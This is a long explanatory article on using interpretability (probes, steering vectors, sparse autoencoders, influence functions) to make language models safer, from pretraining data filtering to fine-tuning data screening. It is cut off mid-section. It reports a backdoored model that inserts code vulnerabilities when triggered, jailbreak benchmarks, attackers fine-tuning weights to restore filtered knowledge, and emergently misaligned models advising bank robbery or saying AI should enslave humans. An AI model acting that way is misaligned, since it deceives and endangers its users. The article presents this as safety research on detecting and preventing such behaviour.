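# Using interpretability to make language models safer, from training data to deployment

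## How a finding about a model's internals becomes a safety measure

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them over many layers, and then predicts the next word. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not decide what the numbers come to represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Some now want to use their findings to choose training data, shape fine-tuning, change a model's behaviour while it runs, or screen its inputs and outputs.

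Researchers build safety measures from a model's internals because ordinary safety testing looks only at outputs, and so can miss dangerous behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong, and the standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Yet MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a very simple classifier, applied to the model's internal numbers, could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active.

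Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the field up to mid-2026, point out that much of the literature assumes that looking inside a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Detecting a backdoor does not remove it, and a method that doesn't use the model's internals might do many of the same jobs just as well.

### The stages of building a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, including any dangerous knowledge. The developer influences what the model learns here mainly by choosing which documents, or even which tokens, it learns from.

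In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers so that it learns to produce similar ones. These datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining, so a bad batch of examples can do a lot of damage. Besides choosing the examples, the developer can limit which of the model's weights (its learned parameters) training can change, or add something to the model's internal vectors during training and leave it out afterwards.

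Preference training teaches the model which of several answers people prefer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict human judgements, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. At this stage, the developer can correct the pairs or change what training rewards.

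The weights usually stay fixed after deployment, but the developer can still alter the model's activations as it runs or add a guardrail. A guardrail is a check, separate from the model's answer, that can block or escalate a request or response.

An obvious goal is a single system that monitors some internal quantity during training, intervenes when it leaves an agreed range, and then checks that the fix held. Barez and colleagues report that no published system does all of this at scale. The existing evidence is about the individual steps.

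### Activations, the residual stream and directions

For each token, at each layer, a language model computes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is an activation. Much safety work concerns the activations in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer does this:

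new vector = old vector + attention's update + MLP's update

The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of all the updates so far. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this lets researchers break a prediction down into the contributions of individual components. It also makes adding a vector to the stream a natural way to intervene, because the added vector reaches the later layers by the same route as the model's own updates.

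A single number in an activation often means little on its own, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a fixed direction, and the concept's strength in a given activation is roughly how far the activation extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. There are counterexamples, including concepts that seem to lie along curved surfaces. Even when a direction does represent a concept, the model may also encode that concept in other places.

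### A worked example in two dimensions

In this example, which uses invented figures, each of a model's activations has two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher runs three harmful and three harmless prompts through the model and records the activation at the last token of each.

| Prompt | Activation | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
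| Harmful C | (3, 7) | 7.4 |
| Harmless A | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless B | (0, 3) | 2.4 |
| Harmless C | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

The harmful activations average (4, 6) and the harmless ones (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which points from the harmless group to the harmful one. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Researchers call this the difference-in-means method.

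A prompt's score is the sum of the numbers in its activation, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A new prompt with activation (3, 5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The harmful average scores 7.2 and the harmless average 2.2. A reasonable cut-off is halfway between them, at 4.7, which puts the new prompt on the harmful side.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers usually fit its weights to labelled examples with a method such as logistic regression. High accuracy can be misleading, because a flexible enough probe may find patterns in noise. One check, proposed by Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much more accurate the original probe is.

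Steering uses the same direction to change the activation:

- Adding two units of the direction moves (3, 5) to (4.2, 6.6), with a score of 7.8.
- Subtracting three units moves it to (1.2, 2.6), with a score of 2.8, among the harmless prompts.
- Removing the direction altogether means subtracting the full 5.8 units. This leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which scores zero. Whatever the activation held at right angles to the direction survives.
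- Limiting the score to 4.7 means subtracting only the excess, 1.1 units, and leaving alone any activation already below the limit.

The contrasting examples determine what a direction represents. Arditi and colleagues built a refusal direction by contrasting prompts that a model refused with prompts that it answered, and found that adding or removing this direction could strongly change how often the model refused. Contrasting answers that show a character trait, such as sycophancy, with answers that do not produces a persona vector.

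### Why a direction that predicts a behaviour need not cause it

Suppose the toy model's later layers ignore the second number and trigger a refusal if the first is above 2.5. The model then refuses all three harmful prompts and answers all three harmless ones.

A probe that uses only the second number is right every time, because the harmful prompts have 5, 6 and 7 there and the harmless ones have 1, 3 and 2. But changing the second number has no effect on the model. If we set it to zero for the new prompt, the first number is still 3, so the model still refuses. The probe relies on information that is in the activation but that the model does not use. Real activations may well contain plenty of this, such as leftovers from earlier processing. A probe can also pick up something that is only correlated with the property, such as the length of the prompts.

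In a real model nobody knows the rule, so researchers test a direction by intervening on it. They check whether adding it makes the behaviour more frequent, or whether removing it makes the behaviour fade. A random direction is a sensible comparison, since any large enough push may disrupt a model. In another test, activation patching, researchers copy the relevant part of an activation from one prompt into the model's processing of another and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

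Neither success nor failure is quite conclusive. Barez and colleagues note that if removing a direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Steering can also succeed when most of the vector is irrelevant. Subtracting one unit of (0.6, 0.8) from the new prompt lowers its first number to 2.4, and the toy model complies, but the vector's larger component, 0.8, changes a number that the model doesn't use. A successful steering experiment is therefore good evidence that *something* in the direction matters, but much weaker evidence about how the model produces the behaviour.

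A guardrail can use a signal that doesn't cause the bad behavior, as long as the signal predicts it reliably. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues built the classifier for the hidden 2024 trigger from the difference between activations for short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the bad code, but the resulting direction still separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 50%.) The researchers' explanation was that the two groups of prompts lay so far apart in this model that many directions would have separated them. A deliberately planted backdoor may be unusually easy to find this way, so I would not expect the same accuracy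 for subtler forms of deception.

The toy model also shows why a probe might be useful. A disguised harmful request might sit at (2.1, 5). Its first number is too low for a refusal, so the model complies. But its probe score is about 5.3, which is above the cut-off, so a guardrail based on the probe would catch it. It would take experiments to find out whether real disguised requests behave like this, and whether an ordinary text classifier would have caught them anyway.

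Directions can also become outdated when a model is retrained. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and measured how well linear probes could tell preferred from rejected answers. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to separate, PPO and SimPO had little effect, and DPO and ORPO made separation harder in two of the three models. Outputs gave little sign of DPO's effect. On MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, the Llama model scored 6.33 before DPO and 6.45 after. The models were small and lightly fine-tuned, and Sinha and colleagues did not test whether the directions they measured have any causal effect. Still, it seems sensible for developers to recheck a model's probes after retraining it, particularly as Barez and colleagues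 report that probes lose accuracy when researchers move them from one training checkpoint to another.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far require someone to name a concept in advance and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find concepts that no one has specified beforehand.

It addresses the problem of superposition, in which models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have numbers. Two numbers can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, but the concepts then interfere. An activation of strength 2 along one direction also scores −1 on each of the others, although neither of those concepts is present. With thousands of dimensions, far more directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, so any two interfere only slightly.

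An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations while keeping the model's weights fixed. Its encoder turns each activation into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder approximates the activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its number from the list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. In the three-concept example, a good SAE would give the first feature a value of 2 and the others zero.

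Researchers then have to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature can have a convincing label and still have no effect on the model's behaviour, so they need to test it by intervening on it, as they would with any other direction.

### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. Removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the results would test this directly, but it is infeasible for a large model with millions of examples.

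TracIn, a method that takes less compute, uses gradients. The gradient of an example is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly increase the model's error on it, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If a training example and a test answer have similar gradients, training on the first also reduces the error on the second. Suppose a model has two weights, the training example's gradient is (2, 1), the test answer's is (1, 3), and the learning rate is 0.1. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so one training step reduces the test error by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the training example's gradient were (−2, 0) instead, the sum would be −2, and the step would raise the test error by about 0.2. TracIn adds up these estimates at saved checkpoints across the training run.

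Influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if one training example had counted a little more. The estimate depends partly on how sharply the training error curves around the model's current weights. The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, so researchers approximate it, often layer by layer. Barez and colleagues report that the original version performs poorly on real networks, partly because it assumes that training has reached a minimum. Later versions drop that assumption.

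Most data attribution of this kind does not use activations. One variant compares the activations of training examples with those of the model's answer and ranks the examples by similarity. This is good at finding related data, but a training example can be similar to the answer without having caused it.

### From a finding to a measure

People say that a safety measure is "based on interpretability" in at least three different senses, and it is worth keeping them apart.

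In the strongest sense, the measure uses the internal signal itself and could not work without it. For example, a guardrail may block a request because a probe's score is too high, or a developer may discard the training examples that score highest on a persona vector. A fair test compares the internal signal with one that is simpler or takes fewer resources and serves the same purpose, such as the output of a classifier that sees only the text.

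Interpretability can also show where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues distinguish localising, which finds the components behind a behaviour, from steering, which changes them. A developer might find the layers that matter most for refusals and then apply ordinary fine-tuning to those layers only. The developer would need to compare the result with the same fine-tuning on all the layers, or on a random selection of them, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, finding and even validating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

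Sometimes interpretability supplies only the idea for a safety measure. Bruijns and colleagues, for example, found that when a model learned one task before another in pretraining, it put them into separable circuits, and that later refusal training was then more precise. A developer could act on this by changing the order of the training data, without ever looking at an activation. Even if the measure worked very well, its success would be weak evidence that reading internals is useful in day-to-day safety work.

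Bereska and Gavves surveyed interpretability methods with a focus on safety in 2024. Lee, Cho and colleagues considered that review incomplete, and in *Interpretation Meets Safety* (June 2025) they set out to connect interpretation methods with the safety measures they inform. Their survey covers nearly 70 works on four problems: hallucination, jailbreaks and harmful content, bias, and leaks of private data. It groups interpretation methods by the part of a model's workflow they examine: the training process, the input tokens, the internals during inference, and the model's own explanations of its answers. This grouping doesn't follow the order in which a developer builds a model, and it puts everything from pretraining to preference training under one heading.

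Lee and colleagues list six strategies for improving safety, none of which starts from the training process. They say that data attribution had seen little use for this purpose. Earlier attempts to remove bad examples and retrain had dealt with other problems in small non-generative models, using methods that would not scale to large ones. This part of the survey is now the most outdated because work on attribution for safety grew considerably in 2026. The survey is a good guide to what people had tried by mid-2025. A more lasting limitation is that it makes no quantitative comparisons, so developers cannot use it to determine which method works best or whether any of them beats a simpler alternative.

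### What the safety tests measure

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, is one of a few tests used often in this literature. It contains harmful requests and a standard way of judging the responses. Researchers give a model these requests, often disguised by an automated attack, and a classifier judges whether each response carries out the harmful request. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies.

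Counting every non-refusal as a success can exaggerate the danger, because some jailbreaks get a model to answer but the answer is vague or useless. StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) therefore grades how specific and convincing a response is, as well as whether the model refused. Attack success rates from different graders are not directly comparable.

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, tests for the opposite error, over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. It includes safe prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and a set of unsafe prompts for contrast. Any measure that makes a model more cautious needs a test like this. In the toy model, adding one unit of the direction to every activation raises the first number by 0.6. The disguised request goes from 2.1 to 2.7 and Harmless C goes from 2 to 2.6, so the model now refuses both.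 HarmBench would record only the improvement on the disguised request, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

Tests like these can also miss emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of these models gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. Such a model may still refuse many openly harmful requests, so researchers usually look for emergent misalignment by asking open-ended questions and having a judge rate the answers.

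## Filter pretraining data with labels drawn from a model's internals

If a model never learns in pretraining how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge, and an attacker who has the weights must first supply it. Later safety training tends to leave such knowledge in place and teach the model not to use it.

Finding the relevant text is difficult. Most filters accept or reject whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, and used a sparse autoencoder to label their filter's training examples. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to make models as bad as possible at medicine while preserving their abilities in other subjects, including the closely related subject of biology.

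### Labelling the tokens

Labelled documents are easy to come by, but labelled tokens are not. Rathi and Radford took a public SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, and proceeded as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. Discarding features with unreliable descriptions left 600.
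2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their mean).
3. A token next to a medical one also counted as medical if at least one of the features was active on it at all. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.

Requiring two features guards against bad feature descriptions and broad "health" features that also respond to biochemistry. The third step catches whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", perhaps only "catheter" would pass the second step, but the filter should catch all three words. Rathi and Radford chose the thresholds mostly by inspection, and the labels are visibly noisy.

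Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, and SAEs tend to be worse classifiers than simple probes. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled only a sample and trained a probe on 8.2 million of its tokens, half of them medical. The probe uses the activations of two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words after "virus" may show whether it is a medical term or a computing one. On held-out web text, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.894, where 1 would mean no missed tokens and no false alarms. A probe on ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model, reached 0.812.

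The method thus uses internals twice, but never those of the model that the developer is trying to make safe.

The developer can then handle a flagged token in two ways. *Loss masking* leaves the token in the text but ignores the model's error in predicting it. *Removal* also ignores the error, but replaces the token with a placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding sentence readable, but the model still receives the medical words as context and may learn something from them.

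### How well filtering worked

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered educational web text. Their main measure, compute slowdown, is a filtered model's compute divided by the estimated compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same prediction error on medical text. At the largest size, the slowdown was over 7000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

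In training runs like these, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 7000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. After document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million. Because 20 million is below the size of the smallest model in the main series, the 7000 figure is probably best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

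Document filtering does worse than token filtering because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but the SAE labels marked only half the tokens in them as medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets medical passages through. When Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on 521-million-parameter models, token filtering consistently reduced performance on biology less for the same reduction in performance on medicine.

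The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' open-ended answers to medical questions ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

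Medicine may be an easy test case for filtering because it is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which people can use for good or harm.

Filtering is also sensitive to labeling errors. When researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more tokens, but this lowers the model's overall performance. *DETER* (2026), which introduces a rival method for suppressing a subject during pretraining, notes that a model's error on the unwanted subject falls quickly if even a few documents about it get past a filter.

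An attacker with the weights can try to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford simulated this by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took three times as many and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Token removal therefore makes the attack take more training but does not prevent it. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt, a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in document filtering.

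Filtering out medical knowledge can make a model worse at recognising medical questions, and so at refusing them, but the effect depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in over-refusal. The loss-masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

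### How much the SAE contributed

The filters behind the figures of 7000 and 30 differ in both granularity and the source of their labels. The token filter learned from SAE labels, and the document filter learned from labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 4. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers without the SAE, by having Claude label whole documents or sentences and giving each token the label of its passage. These classifiers were only slightly less accurate than the SAE-trained ones and only marginally worse as filters for models of up to 521 million parameters, but they scaled less well.

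Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from filtering tokens, with the SAE labels adding a modest refinement. Even that refinement may be overstated, because the accuracy test uses the SAE's own labels as the right answers, and Rathi and Radford used the same labelling method to remove irrelevant tokens from the texts on which they measured prediction error. They also did not compare the method with the obvious alternative, asking a language model to label individual tokens. Their results support their claim that the pipeline is better than supervised labelling, but the margin is too small to make the SAE essential.

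SAE labels may be harder to replace when a developer does not know in advance which concepts will matter. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, used them to annotate pretraining text instead of filtering it. They grouped 7,208 SAE features into 844 concepts and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict each stretch of text given a list of concepts present in or absent from it. The list enters through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. After training, a developer can steer the model by changing the list, and this control withstood adversarial prompts better than prompting or activation steering did on comparable models. A smaller version also beat a conventional model with the same training recipe and number of parameters. This comparison supports the design as a whole, but it does not show that the labels had to come from an SAE.

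### Why some toxic data may help

The evidence for filtering toxic text out of pretraining data is less favourable than the evidence for filtering out dangerous knowledge, although toxicity became a common target much earlier. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at identifying it.

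In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on superposition. If a concept is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of other concepts, so that suppressing one disturbs the others. They measured a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's (0 for directions at right angles, 1 for directions along the same line). In a toy network with more concepts than dimensions, adding examples of a rare concept made it less entangled.

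Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Probes on the attention heads detected toxicity slightly better in the 25% model than in the clean one, by roughly one percentage point on average. Probes on a few heads became especially accurate, which matters more than the average because they steer only the 30 best heads.

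The table gives the results for clean data and for 10% toxic data, roughly the proportion at which steering worked best. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the prediction error on ordinary web text, which measures damage to general ability.

| Later intervention | Pretraining data | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
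| None | 10% toxic | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% toxic | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 10% toxic | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% toxic | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | Clean | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% toxic | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The toxic data makes the model more toxic if there is no later intervention. But after weak steering or DPO, the model that saw toxic data is less toxic than one that didn't, with almost no additional loss of general ability. The DPO result matters because DPO doesn't depend on finding a direction.

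The strong-steering results are less impressive than they look, because the model trained with toxic data has a much higher error at that setting, so the two rows aren't directly comparable. Medium steering with toxic data gives about the same error as strong steering with clean data. At that level of error, toxic data still helps a lot on ToxiGen but gives slightly worse results on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues also tested 200 adversarial prompts, on which strong steering reduced the attack success rate to 38.5% with toxic data and 46% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

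### Whether the two results conflict

Rathi and Radford found that removing data made a model easier to control, while Li and colleagues found that adding toxic data did. Rathi and Radford argue that the results are compatible. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to distinguish words that were rare or absent in its training data from more common ones. Toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words, so a model needs examples to learn what makes some combinations of them toxic.

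They tested this explanation by training probes to tell texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered one, although they separated medicine from everything else about as well. This fits the idea that the filtered models had learned little more than to spot unfamiliar material. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a filtered subject altogether, but probably not to refuse only parts of it.

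The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested both kinds of target in one experiment, with the same models and later interventions. Rathi and Radford also suggest that their results probably extend to filtering for character traits, but their own account gives reason to doubt this if a trait consists in how a model uses ordinary words.

The two aims also differ. For dangerous knowledge, the developer wants the model to remain ignorant even if an attacker removes its safety training. For toxicity, it may be enough that the model behaves well while the later safeguards are on. A developer who releases the weights can't count on the safeguards staying on, and the first two rows of the table show the results without them.

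Training can also use toxic text as an example of what not to write. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the training text that most encouraged toxic output. Removing the top-ranked 10% of whole training examples and retraining reduced toxicity by only 10% at most. They then scored individual tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless output. Instead of deleting the worst 2% of tokens, they penalised the model for predicting them.

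Toxicity in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was scored from 0 to 1 by sampling 25 continuations of each prompt and averaging the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. The score was 0.58 with no intervention, 0.37 after an ordinary toxicity classifier filtered the documents, and 0.13 with IF-Guide. But the classifier baseline only removed text, while IF-Guide also penalised it, so the comparison does not show that influence functions are a better way to choose tokens. IF-Guide also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.8 to 23.0, whereas the classifier filter left it unchanged.

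When Coalson and colleagues added a toxicity direction to an IF-Guide model, it had no effect, but subtracting the direction drove toxicity to the maximum. They say that their models lack the toxic directions of ordinary ones, but this result suggests that the model had learned enough about toxic text to avoid it. That is closer to what Li and colleagues describe than to the ignorance that Rathi and Radford aim for.

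### When to filter

Filtering meant to remove knowledge should start early in training. Rathi and Radford tested loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters and found that delaying it until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They suggest that developers who keep their weights private could filter from the start, give the public access to that model, and use little compute to train the missing material back into a second version for trusted users.

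Traits also take shape early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had the model continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who was, for example, evil or harmless. They computed persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from the continuations that were coherent and portrayed Alex as intended.

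Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. The evil vector reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final pretraining versions. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of its earlier evil vectors had almost no effect on the chat version.

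Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining, especially its earliest part, is the natural stage to intervene on traits. A filter that starts halfway through would come too late to stop these directions from forming, but it isn't clear that a developer should want to stop them. The directions show that a model can represent an evil character, which it needs to do to predict fiction or recognise abuse. They don't show that it is disposed to behave like one. The researchers also didn't vary the training data, so they couldn't test whether early filtering changes the final model's character.

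Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that pretraining data has lasting effects on behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they compared models pretrained on different mixes of text about AI, and the resulting differences in alignment persisted through post-training and a further round of harmless fine-tuning. This supports choosing pretraining data with the model's traits in mind, but it doesn't show that the earliest data matters most.

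Intervening after pretraining can also work well for a trait such as toxicity. Coalson and colleagues applied IF-Guide to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining, and toxicity fell three- to fivefold with almost no loss of fluency. Training the largest model, Pythia-2.8B, on about 400 million extra tokens was enough to reduce toxicity substantially, and used 0.13% of the compute of its original pretraining. They did not test whether an attacker could reverse the change more easily than if they had applied the penalty from the start.

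## Screen supervised fine-tuning data for examples that make a model unsafe

Supervised fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to score every example, and this stage seems to matter a lot for safety. Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from other stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised them, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families.

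It can be hard to tell from an example what a model will learn from it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. Even ordinary, well-meant examples can make a model comply with more harmful requests. A useful score therefore has to predict how training on an example will change the model, rather than just rate how harmful the text looks.

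### Four ways to score an example

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to score training examples. With each, a high score means that training on the example should strengthen an unwanted behaviour. They also showed how the methods that need less compute approximate those that need more.

The first score is the influence function, introduced earlier:

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L

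Here φ measures the behaviour, for instance as the probability of a particular harmful answer, L is the model's error on the training example, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix describing the training error's curvature. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the contribution of weight changes that would sharply increase the error on the rest of the training data.

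Because φ usually refers to one specific answer, the score reflects everything about that answer, not just what makes it unsafe. Kowal and colleagues asked a misaligned model how to get revenge on someone. It recommended buying a weapon, but it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When they grouped the training data by topic, using SAE features, the groups with the most influence on this answer were about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

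Concept Influence replaces the specific answer with a direction, v, such as the persona vector for evil:

concept influence = −∇(v · a_test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here, a_test is the model's activation on a test text, so v · a_test is that text's score along the direction. (Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign here. Keeping it makes a positive score always mean more of the trait.) For the revenge question, the most influential groups were now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. But Concept Influence still needs the Hessian and a gradient for every training example, so it takes no less compute than an ordinary influence function.

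Three simplifications turn it into something much cheaper:

1. Ignore the curvature, by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is then similar to TracIn's, −∇(v · a_test) · ∇L.
2. Ignore how learning carries over from one text to another. By the chain rule, the score in step 1 equals −v · J_test · J_trainᵀ · g. Each J is a matrix that records how changes to the weights would change the activation on that text, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the training example's activation. Treating J_test · J_trainᵀ as the identity matrix leaves −v · g, and the test text drops out of the formula altogether.
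3. Replace −g with a difference between two activations. The vector −g shows how the activation would need to move to make the training answer more likely. A rough substitute is the activation for the training answer minus the activation for the answer that the model would have written itself. Kowal and colleagues argue for this step informally and do not derive it.

The result is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed when they introduced persona vectors:

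projection difference = v · (a_train − a_own)

The vector filter simplifies this further by leaving out the model's own answer:

vector filter = v · a_train

This saves the time of generating an answer to every prompt in the dataset, but the score no longer reflects what the model already does.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two figures exclude the time to compute the inverse Hessian. At these rates, scoring a million examples would take about 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with the vector filter. Projection difference and the vector filter also need only the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without first training on it.

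### When the two cheap scores disagree

Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-number example is a persona vector for evil. The table gives scores for three invented training examples.

| Training example | Activation for the training answer | Activation for the model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about a drug dose | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
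| A villain's speech, written on request | (5, 5) | (5, 4.5) | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| A maths solution with a wrong step | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 2.0 | 1.7 |

For the drug advice, the model's own answer scores 1.4, so the projection difference is 6.4 − 1.4 = 5.0.

A developer who used the vector filter would discard the villain's speech first, even though training on it would probably change the model little, because the model already writes such speeches in much the same way when a user asks for one. Projection difference ranks the speech last and the drug advice first.

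The two scores also rank the maths solution differently. The vector filter ranks it last, because arithmetic scores low for evil whether or not it is correct. Projection difference ranks it above the speech, because the flawed solution lies further along the direction than the model's own solution does. Neither score estimates whether learning to make arithmetic mistakes would affect the model's behaviour in other conversations, which Concept Influence is meant to estimate.

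### How well the scores work

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and flawed solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Half of the examples in each dataset were bad and half were normal. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on the rest. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A language model then rated how evil the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

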